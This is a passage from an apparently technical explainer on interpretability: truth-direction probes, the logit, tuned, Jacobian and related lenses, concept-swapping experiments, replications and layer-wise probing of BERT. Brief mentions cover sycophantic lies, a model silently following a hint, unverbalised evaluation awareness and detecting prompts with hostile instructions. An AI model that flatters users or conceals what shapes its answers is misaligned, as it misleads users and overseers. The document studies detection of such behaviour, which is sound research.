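Finally, they intervened. They added the direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured whether the model's answer changed from "FALSE" to "TRUE" or the reverse. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated the altered statement with as much confidence as a real example of the opposite kind. These are some of the results on the Spanish vocabulary statements:

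| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City statements and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first two methods classified these statements about equally well, yet their directions had very different effects in the smaller model. High accuracy on new data is therefore a poor guide to how much a direction affects the output. The last row weakens the claim that the direction represents truth, because a direction for likely text also worked surprisingly well. This may be because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in this dataset. Running the same intervention on negated vocabulary statements,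 where the correlation was −0.89, would have separated the two more clearly. Marks and Tegmark also accept that they couldn't distinguish truth from common belief, because their statements were so uncontroversial.

### Whether truth directions generalise

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that true and false statements often separate, but the direction that separates them depends on more factors than Marks and Tegmark's results suggested. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that when statements are negated, more capable models represent truth more consistently than less capable ones.

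How well a truth probe transfers to negated statements depends heavily on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one (0.5 is chance). Probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on that dataset from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated city statements was close to 0. They ranked almost every true negated statement below the false ones, as the calculation above predicts when $c$ is greater than 1. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. An earlier study had proposed that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which reverses under negation, but it had examined only layer 12, where the two are about equally strong.

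Poulis and colleagues also found that asking "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the probe directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those without the question. Harder statements were a bigger obstacle. A probe trained to check statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, even though true and false statements about them were almost indistinguishable in the two-dimensional plot, so a heavily mixed plot can still contain a fair amount of information. The harder statements were also longer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that length explained part of the drop in score.

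Changes in wording can weaken the separation even when the probe is retrained. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered text. AUROC fell as the text became less like what the models had probably seen in training, even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. When a probe fails to transfer to reworded text, the cause may therefore be a weaker separation in the new activations as well as a direction that no longer fits.

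Several studies report that truth directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, used 50 examples per direction and found cosines between −0.15 and 0.15 across three kinds of question in two small models. Such low cosines could mean that the model has no common representation of truth, or they could result from noise. In the 200-point example, if the groups really were 3 standard deviations apart, two independent estimates of the direction between them would have a cosine of only about 0.10, because noise contributes a component of length 9 to each. Splitting one task's examples in half and comparing the two resulting directions would show how high a cosine to expect when the true direction is the same.

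An ordinary cosine also gives full weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, replaced it with

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions of two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5), and suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, but the corrected one is 0.995, and the two probes would rank almost every activation the same way. Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the corrected cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

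Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. However, the probes scored close to chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked on every one, and the researchers conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones.

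*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* seems to contradict this, since its probes did much worse on a new task even after training on all the others. But Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every dataset they tested it on. If three tasks had perpendicular truth directions, the sum of those directions would work on all three tasks but might fail on a fourth. A joint probe can therefore succeed whether the tasks share one representation or the probe combines several separate ones, and only testing on a task left out of training can help distinguish these cases.

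Ying and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions, and they raise the same possibility to explain the results. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along each direction while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer by about 5%. Steering along the general direction, which had been the better detector across datasets, lowered it by 0.07. All the effects were small, and the factual questions may have favoured directions found on factual data.

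## Reading each layer as word predictions with the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Unlike probes and coloured plots, a lens doesn't need labels that a researcher chooses in advance. It lists the highest-scoring tokens for an activation, which serve as a rough description of it. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all finish with the model's unembedding but treat the activation differently before that step. The same layer can therefore appear to contain nonsense, an intermediate step or the final answer, depending on the lens.

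### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A model normally applies its final normalisation and unembedding only to the output of its last layer. The logit lens applies them to an earlier one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_{\ell,t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell,t})\big)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The lens needs no training because the model already contains both parts.

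Take a toy model with two numbers per activation and a vocabulary of four tokens. The rows of its unembedding are (2, 1) for "Paris", (1, 2) for "France", (−1, 1) for "the" and (2, −1) for "Rome". Each score is the dot product of the activation with the token's row:

| Layer | Activation | "Paris" | "France" | "the" | "Rome" | Rank of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
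| 2 | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 8 | 7 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

The probability of "Paris" rises from 3.5% to 26% and then 72%. The example leaves out normalisation. RMSNorm would divide the four scores by the same number, which changes the probabilities but not the ranks. Ranks are useful because a display of top guesses can leave out high-scoring words. In GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, a word at rank 40 outscores 99.9% of the vocabulary but doesn't appear as a top guess.

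The usual plot is a heatmap with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. In nostalgebraist's version, the input tokens run along the bottom and the tokens that come next run along the top. Each cell shows the top-scoring prediction for the next token, so the column above "175" shows candidates for the token after "175". The cell's colour shows that candidate's logit, and an outline means it matches the model's final prediction.

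The text in that example was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, and the model was a 48-layer GPT-2. In the column for "175", the lens predicted "million" at some layers and a comma at later ones, although the text continued with "billion". In the column for the fragment "aut", it predicted "oreceptor" and then, at later layers, the correct "oregressive". In many columns, the predictions changed from nonsense to words of the right general type, and then to something close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

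A column shows only the information that has reached that position. In another example, the text repeated a phrase ending in "plasma", and the model correctly predicted the word the second time. At the position that made the prediction, "plasma" ranked poorly until the last few layers. But at the word's first occurrence, the lens ranked it unusually high for much of the network, and nostalgebraist suggests that later layers copied it from there. Someone looking only at the final column might have concluded that the model had lost the word and then worked it out again.

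### Why early layers look like noise

An early layer may store information in different coordinates from the last layer. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its activations at every layer without losing information, and the logit lens would then return nonsense. Suppose an early activation in the toy model is (2, −3) and the later layers rotate it by 90 degrees to (3, 2), so the final prediction is "Paris". The logit lens applied to (2, −3) gives "Rome" a score of 7 and "Paris" only 1.

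It isn't clear how much of this happens in real models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the covariance matrices of activations differ more the further apart two layers are. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Both results could be right, because covariance also changes when different concepts vary at different layers, even if each concept keeps its direction throughout.

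Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens can favour some tokens regardless of the text. This happens when the later layers add a vector whose average is far from zero, because the final unembedding may depend on that vector and the lens leaves it out. They measured the effect in GPT-Neo-2.7B as the KL divergence (the measure of mismatch that t-SNE minimises) between the model's average prediction and the lens's. It was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens gave typical output tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability. For comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. Massive activations can add to the distortion.

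Some early activations may also not yet contain anything like a next-token prediction. In OPT-125M and BLOOM, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-2, readings almost never looked like the input after the first layer. A noisy row in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence about what the layer contains, and heatmaps of different models may not show the same kind of information.

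### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to correct both problems by training a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the vector approximates the average of what the later layers add. In the example above, a matrix that rotates vectors by 90 degrees would recover (3, 2) and therefore "Paris".

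Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. If the model gives "Paris" 80% and "Rome" 20%, and the lens gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.28 bits. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the word that comes next in the text, so predicting the text better than the model does would not lower the divergence. The researchers initialised $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix and trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. Training the lenses for all layers took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

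The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family tested. In one GPT-Neo-2.7B heatmap, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. A tuned lens trained for one layer also works fairly well on nearby layers, and a lens trained on one model works fairly well on fine-tuned versions of that model. For example, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B did almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

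Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens depends on the same directions as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's reading, then removed each one from the activations at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

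The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about which questions need more layers. For each question in 11 multiple-choice tasks, the researchers recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing and how late in training the model had settled on its answer. With the tuned lens, the two were positively correlated in every task, so questions that took longer to learn tended to need more layers. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

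The team used the tuned lens's layer-by-layer predictions to detect prompts containing hostile instructions. Detection was almost perfect on five of nine tasks, but a simpler method, which measured how unusual the activations were at a single middle layer, did about as well or better on eight.

A more serious objection is that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer when the model needs an intermediate step. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026. One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model needs to identify the spider before it can answer "8", so a researcher would want to see "spider" at the layers where the model has identified it.

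Suppose a later layer adds 5 to the logit of "8" whenever the strength of the "spider" direction is above 1. In the training texts, that strength is always 0 or 2. A lens trained to match the final output learns that a strength of 2 goes with a high score for "8", so it shows "8" at layers that contain only "spider". The Jacobian lens instead uses the effects of tiny changes, and raising the strength from 2 to 2.01 doesn't change the logit of "8". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, similarly explains the lens's advantage by saying that tiny changes reveal what is in the activation now, with less of what later layers usually compute from it.

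Skipping ahead to the final prediction is a problem only if the aim is to find intermediate steps. The tuned lens is still a sensible choice for showing how early someone could predict the model's output from its activations.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens starts with a derivative. A small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the later layers and changes the final activation at that position and at later ones. The lens averages this effect over positions and over about 1,000 prompts:

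$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The derivative is a matrix called a Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final activation per unit change in coordinate $j$ of the earlier activation. If the later layers rotate every activation by 90 degrees, the Jacobian is that rotation matrix, and the lens correctly decodes (2, −3) as "Paris".

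If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, $J_\ell h$ equals $h$ and the formula becomes that of the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore means assuming that a change at layer $\ell$ reaches the final layer unaltered. This is nearly true in the last several layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit and Jacobian lenses agree closely.

Averaging the Jacobian over prompts separates a direction's general effect from its effect in one text. Strengthening the "basketball" direction might make "Chicago" more likely in one prompt and "court" in another, but it should make "basketball" more likely in many. Enough prompts are needed for the prompt-specific effects to average out. If an entry of the Jacobian averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 10 across prompts, the typical error in the average is about 0.3 with 1,000 prompts and 2 with 25. Calculating the average also takes a lot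 of compute, because backpropagation produces one row of the Jacobian at a time. A model with 4,096 numbers per activation needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, though applying the finished lens takes only one matrix multiplication.

Including later positions improves the lens considerably. When a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves facts about Jordan at the word "Jordan", long before they are needed. At that point, "basketball" is a poor guess for the next word but a good one for a word soon afterwards. According to the review, versions of the lens restricted to a single output position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's own tests. Most of the measured gain therefore came from the later positions, although Gurnee and colleagues say that the restricted versions also gave better readings in earlier layers.

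| Lens | What it does to the activation | Fitting | What the top words estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Nothing | None | The next token if the remaining layers added nothing |
| Tuned | Multiplies by $A_\ell$ and adds $b_\ell$ | Matches the model's final predictions | The next token the model will eventually predict |
| Jacobian | Multiplies by $J_\ell$ | Averages the effects of small changes | Words the activation tends to make more likely, now or later |

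The lens's rank plots can show the steps of a calculation. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 must compute 21, then 42, then 49. At the final token, 21 reached rank 1 about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 did so about eight percentage points later, and 49 ranked first only in the last layers. In patching experiments, the three numbers affected the output at these same depths.

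### Swapping one concept for another

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction that corresponds to one token, which Gurnee and colleagues call a lens vector. These vectors can be used to change activations as well as to read them. To replace concept $s$ with concept $t$, the researchers find how much of each lens vector the activation contains and exchange the two amounts:

$$V = [\,v_s\;\; v_t\,], \qquad c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c)-c)$$

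Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the best-fitting amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. For example, if $v_s$ is (1, 0, 0) and $v_t$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (3.6, 0.8, 5) contains 3 of $v_s$ and 1 of $v_t$. Swapping these amounts gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third coordinate stays the same because both lens vectors are zero there.

In the main test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, and then name it. They swapped its choice for an item that wasn't among its ten most likely answers, and the new item reached the top five in 88% of trials.

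This result alone isn't very surprising, because the lens vectors are derived from effects on output words. So the researchers also built concept vectors without the lens. They asked the model to talk about each concept, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the part that a combination of 16 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it brought the new item into the top five in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, which fell to zero when the researchers prevented later layers from writing the concept back into the lens coordinates.

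These figures compare changes of equal size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the original vector's length, so the researchers had to enlarge it about four times as much as the remainder. The test therefore shows that the lens-aligned part has a much stronger effect for its length, but it doesn't directly measure how much each part contributes at its original length.

Swaps can also change an intermediate step. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the intended new answer ranked first 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked best at a depth about 17 percentage points earlier than swapping the answer. This suggests that the first swap doesn't work merely because the "spider" vector already contains some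 of "8", since both swaps would then act through the answer and should work best at similar depths. The review found this argument convincing overall, although in a reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well for some prompts.

The results were weaker when the researchers applied one swap to many kinds of question, for example replacing France with China and asking for the capital, language and continent. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

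### What a list of top words leaves out

The full set of scores keeps almost all the information in an activation. GPT-2's largest version calculates 50,257 scores from an activation of 1,600 numbers, so in principle someone could use the scores to recover almost everything about the activation except its magnitude. Information is lost mainly when people read only the top few scores. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations with combinations of lens vectors, usually no more than 25, and these accounted for at most 10% of the variance at any layer.

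The lens leaves out some information that affects the output. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage whose lines all broke at about the same width. This requires keeping track of the line's length, but no numbers appeared among the lens's top words. Swapping the lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length, number words appeared at twenty positions, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When a word is missing from the lens, the model may therefore still have that information and use it by another route.

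When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed Claude's answer when the task was to name the language, but Claude still continued the text in Spanish.

The lens is also limited by its vocabulary, because each lens vector stands for one token. If the model splits a word such as "Colosseum" into several tokens, the lens can only return fragments or related words. The review gives the example of a model that splits numbers into digits, where "twenty-two" may have a direction of its own that no lens vector matches. Gurnee and colleagues accept this limitation and describe extensions for longer words and phrases. The review also suggests that some tokens may rank too highly because their unembedding vectors are longer. It says this might be why English words appear in the lens output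 when Claude answers in Chinese, although swapping the English words did change the Chinese answer.

Even with the same lens, results depend on which words the researcher counts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used Jacobian lens readings from the start of a model's reply to predict whether it would produce a particular marker. The median AUROC across four benchmarks rose from 0.531, barely above chance, with the readout Anthropic had used to 0.717 with a score based on an extended list of words.

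### Cleaner readings from early layers

*R-Lens*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, tested whether the noisy readings in the first third of the layers come from the Jacobian lens or from the layers themselves. Its hypothesis was that errors build up during backpropagation from the last layer to the early ones. It kept the Jacobian lens's formula but changed how some of the derivatives are calculated.

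One change concerns normalisation. Dividing a vector by its length gives the same result however long the vector is. The exact derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} = \frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(I - \frac{hh^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)$$

and multiplying this matrix by $h$ gives zero. That is awkward for a lens, which works by multiplying a Jacobian by an activation. The R-lens treats the length as a constant, so only $I/\lVert h\rVert$ remains.

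The R-lens makes another change where an MLP multiplies two numbers. If they are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by the product's derivative with respect to it and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. The R-lens halves each contribution so that the total is 6. A similar rule treats part of the MLP's activation function as a constant. None of these changes affects the model's output.

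Across five kinds of prompt, including two-step questions, misspellings and rhymes, the R-lens was better than the Jacobian lens at placing the expected concept among its top ten words. This held for every model except the smallest of each of the two architectures tested, and the improvement was largest on the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the Jacobian lens. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never showed it.

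So at least some of the early noise comes from the Jacobian lens. "Japan" appearing in an early layer might still be only an association with the word "sushi" rather than a step towards the answer. To test this, the researchers removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept in 30 two-step questions. On most models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the other lenses' directions, even when the researchers changed only the first half of the layers. Two smaller models were exceptions in that early-layer test.

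Anthropic published a further version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which distort an average that weights all positions equally. Their method divides the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also uses the R-lens's rules and filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer.

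Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than the earlier two, but they present this as preliminary. Filtering can make a list of words look cleaner without improving the matrix behind it, so a fair comparison would apply the same filter to every lens. Shared tests would also help. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to the many variants, recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark designed for lenses of this kind.

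### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication in 2026 found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2, based on how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 held-out prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it did better at only 1 of 23 layers, where it ranked the prediction 220th and the logit lens ranked it 221st.

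The replication fitted its lens on only 30 texts, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but refitting it on 150 made little difference. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lenses for eight models, used 25 prompts per model. If those lenses work as intended, the small number of texts is unlikely to fully explain the replication's result.

The choice of token positions had a larger effect. In the replication, leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the average of the Jacobian lens's median ranks in the early layers from 8,320 to 408. This fits Ayonrinde and Lindsey's finding that some positions produce very noisy derivatives. The logit lens still did better, with ranks mostly below 50.

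The main measure also favoured the logit lens, but this can't fully explain the Jacobian lens's failure. The logit lens reads out the next token, while the Jacobian lens averages over later tokens too. In a text of 100 tokens, the two positions are the same in only 100 of the 5,050 pairs with $t' \ge t$. But the replication also scored predictions of the next five tokens from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, and the Jacobian lens was 8 to 9 nats worse at every distance. A gap of 8 nats means that it gave the correct token about 3,000 times less probability. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth.

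GPT-2 may be an unusual case. Nostalgebraist developed the logit lens on it, and Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works much better on GPT-2 than on several other models. Small size alone probably isn't the reason. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, applies the Jacobian lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B with a French prompt about the season after summer. The Jacobian lens ranked "season" and "summer" near the top around layers 16 and 17, while the logit lens ranked them 999th or lower. This is only one prompt, but it tests for unspoken concepts, which the GPT-2 replication did not.

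*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core findings held up on a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The GPT-2 result is a good reason to test the Jacobian lens on a new model before using it, but it is weak evidence about whether the swaps in Claude worked.

The replication also showed that common words can distort a comparison of ranks. Both lenses add a fixed amount to each token's score, and this amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing it worsened the logit lens's rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still had the better rank at every layer.

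In another of the replication's attempts, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ made the Jacobian lens score best at 7 of 11 layers. But it scored well by predicting common tokens regardless of the prompt. Its top predictions across all 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. The entries that were kept mostly involved coordinates with massive activations.

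### Checking a lens reading

Reading the words themselves would have exposed that false success immediately, so the first step is to print the top ten words for several unrelated prompts. If the lists hardly change, they describe the lens or the language in general. The opposite mistake is to find meaning in a few suggestive words. Listing ten words for every activation of a 12-token sentence in a 32-layer model produces 3,840 words, and some will seem relevant to almost any topic. It is better to choose the target words before looking at the lists, and to count how often they appear for similar prompts that shouldn't produce them.

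A frequency baseline removes much of the preference for common tokens. For each layer, average every token's score over a large set of unrelated texts and subtract that average:

$$\tilde z_{\ell,i}(h) = z_{\ell,i}(h) - \mathbb{E}_{h'}\big[z_{\ell,i}(h')\big]$$

Here $z_{\ell,i}(h)$ is the score that the lens at layer $\ell$ gives token $i$. Suppose a comma scores 9 on the prompt about webs and 8.8 on average, while "spider" scores 6 on the prompt and −1 on average. The comma has the higher raw score, but subtracting each token's average leaves the comma with 0.2 and "spider" with 7.

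Comparing lenses can reveal errors in the code as well as real differences. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity should reproduce the logit lens exactly, and the GPT-2 replication passed this test. The fitted Jacobian lens should come close to the logit lens in the last few layers. If it doesn't, the fit may be too noisy to trust in earlier layers. If the tuned lens shows the answer at a layer where the other lenses show an intermediate concept, it may be showing an answer the model has not yet computed.

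A claim that a lens can detect some hidden property should be tested against a method that reads only the text. One commenter on the review used the Jacobian lens to detect whether Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, and a simple word-count method scored 0.690. This improvement was below the threshold for success that the commenter had set beforehand.

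The strongest check on a lens reading is to change the activation along the direction that the lens reads and see whether the output changes as predicted. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" should change the model's answer about the number of legs from "8" to "6". It isn't enough for the model to stop answering "8", because damaging the activation could also cause that. Swapping in an unrelated concept with a change of the same size shows how much damage to expect.

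## Training a probe on every layer

A lens can miss information that a model represents, as it did when Claude tracked the length of a line. Researchers can look for such a property directly by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the model's activations on labelled examples. But they have to choose the property in advance, and the probe may learn something that has little to do with how the model represents it.

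The procedure starts with a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and a set of labelled texts. The researcher splits the texts into training, development and test sets, runs them through the model and saves the activation at the same token position in every layer. The next step is to train the same kind of classifier separately on each layer and plot its accuracy on the test texts against depth. For a property with two values, the usual classifier is logistic regression:

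$$P(y=1\mid h_\ell)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b_\ell)}}$$

Here $w_\ell$ is a direction in the activation space of layer $\ell$ and $b_\ell$ is an offset. If $w_\ell$ is (2, −1) and $b_\ell$ is −1, the activation (2, 1) has a score of 2 and a probability of 88%. Training looks for the $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i\mid h_{\ell,i})+\lambda\lVert w_\ell\rVert^2$$

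The first term penalises the probe for assigning low probabilities to the correct labels. The second is regularisation, which penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Picking the best layer from the test results overstates the probe's accuracy. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 80% at each of 32 layers, and the test set has 100 texts. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would score about 88% on average. Testing every layer on the same texts makes the errors similar, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. *LUMOS* (2026), which probes whether an answer is correct, avoids the problem by choosing the layer on development data and reporting the score on test data.

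### How the settings shape the curve

Regularisation can make a curve rise with depth even if the property is equally easy to read at every layer. If the activations in one layer are ten times longer than those in another, weights a tenth as large give the same predictions with a hundredth of the penalty. Activations usually get longer with depth, so a fixed $\lambda$ penalises probes on early layers more than those on late ones. Standardising each coordinate, as *LUMOS* does, removes most of this effect. Choosing $\lambda$ separately for each layer on the development set also helps.

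A probe's accuracy also depends on the number of training texts and the width of the model. Suppose the averages of two groups are 3 standard deviations apart and every coordinate has independent noise. The best linear probe would be right 93% of the time. A probe that uses the difference between the averages of 100 texts per group would score about 68% on new texts in 4,096 dimensions, and 82% in 768. With 10,000 texts per group, it would score 92% in 4,096 dimensions. A wider model can therefore look worse on a small dataset even if its groups are just as far apart. Accuracy on the training texts doesn't reveal this problem, because in so many dimensions a probe can separate a few hundred texts by chance.

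Training the probes on more data tends to flatten the curve of score by layer. A layer with a lot of unrelated variation may need thousands of examples to match a layer where the property stands out, and with enough examples both may reach the same score. Plotting the curve for several training-set sizes shows which differences between layers remain as the training set grows.

### From image classifiers to BERT

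Researchers introduced layer-by-layer probes for language and for images independently in 2016. Alain and Bengio (2016) probed image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block tested, rising slightly only once along the way.

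That smooth improvement may not carry over to language models. ResNet-50 learned to predict the same labels as the probes, so its last layers had to make those labels easy to read. A language model learns to predict tokens, and a property such as part of speech can become easy to read and then harder to read in later layers. Even for images, the probes' scores depended on more than training. On handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network cut the probes' error rate from 8% to 2%.

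Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

The best-known claim from probes concerns BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether its layers follow the order of older language-processing software, which identified parts of speech first, then grammatical structure, then meaning. They used eight tasks, including labelling who did what to whom (semantic roles) and finding expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference).

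Their first measure gives a probe access to every layer at once. The probe receives a weighted sum of a token's activations, and training sets the weights along with the classifier:

$$h = \gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s_\ell h_\ell, \qquad \text{centre of gravity}=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\, s_\ell$$

The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ rescales the weighted sum of the layers. If a probe gives layers 10 and 14 a weight of 0.5 each, its centre of gravity is 12.

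The second measure, the expected layer, depends on how much each layer improves the score. Tenney and colleagues trained one probe on the embeddings alone, another on the embeddings and layer 1, and so on. If $S_\ell$ is the score with access to layers 0 to $\ell$, then

$$\Delta_\ell=S_\ell-S_{\ell-1}, \qquad \text{expected layer}=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta_\ell}$$

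For example, suppose the score is 80 with the embeddings alone, then 88, 92, 92 and 93 as four layers are added. The gains are 8, 4, 0 and 1. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains, (1×8 + 2×4 + 3×0 + 4×1)/13, or about 1.5. The 80 points from the embeddings don't count. Ordinary probes trained on each layer separately can't measure these gains, because information may be spread over several layers or fade after an early one.

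In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures put the tasks in the same broad order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But they placed the tasks at different depths, with most of the improvement in layers 1 to 7 and the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to examples that a probe can guess from shallow clues.

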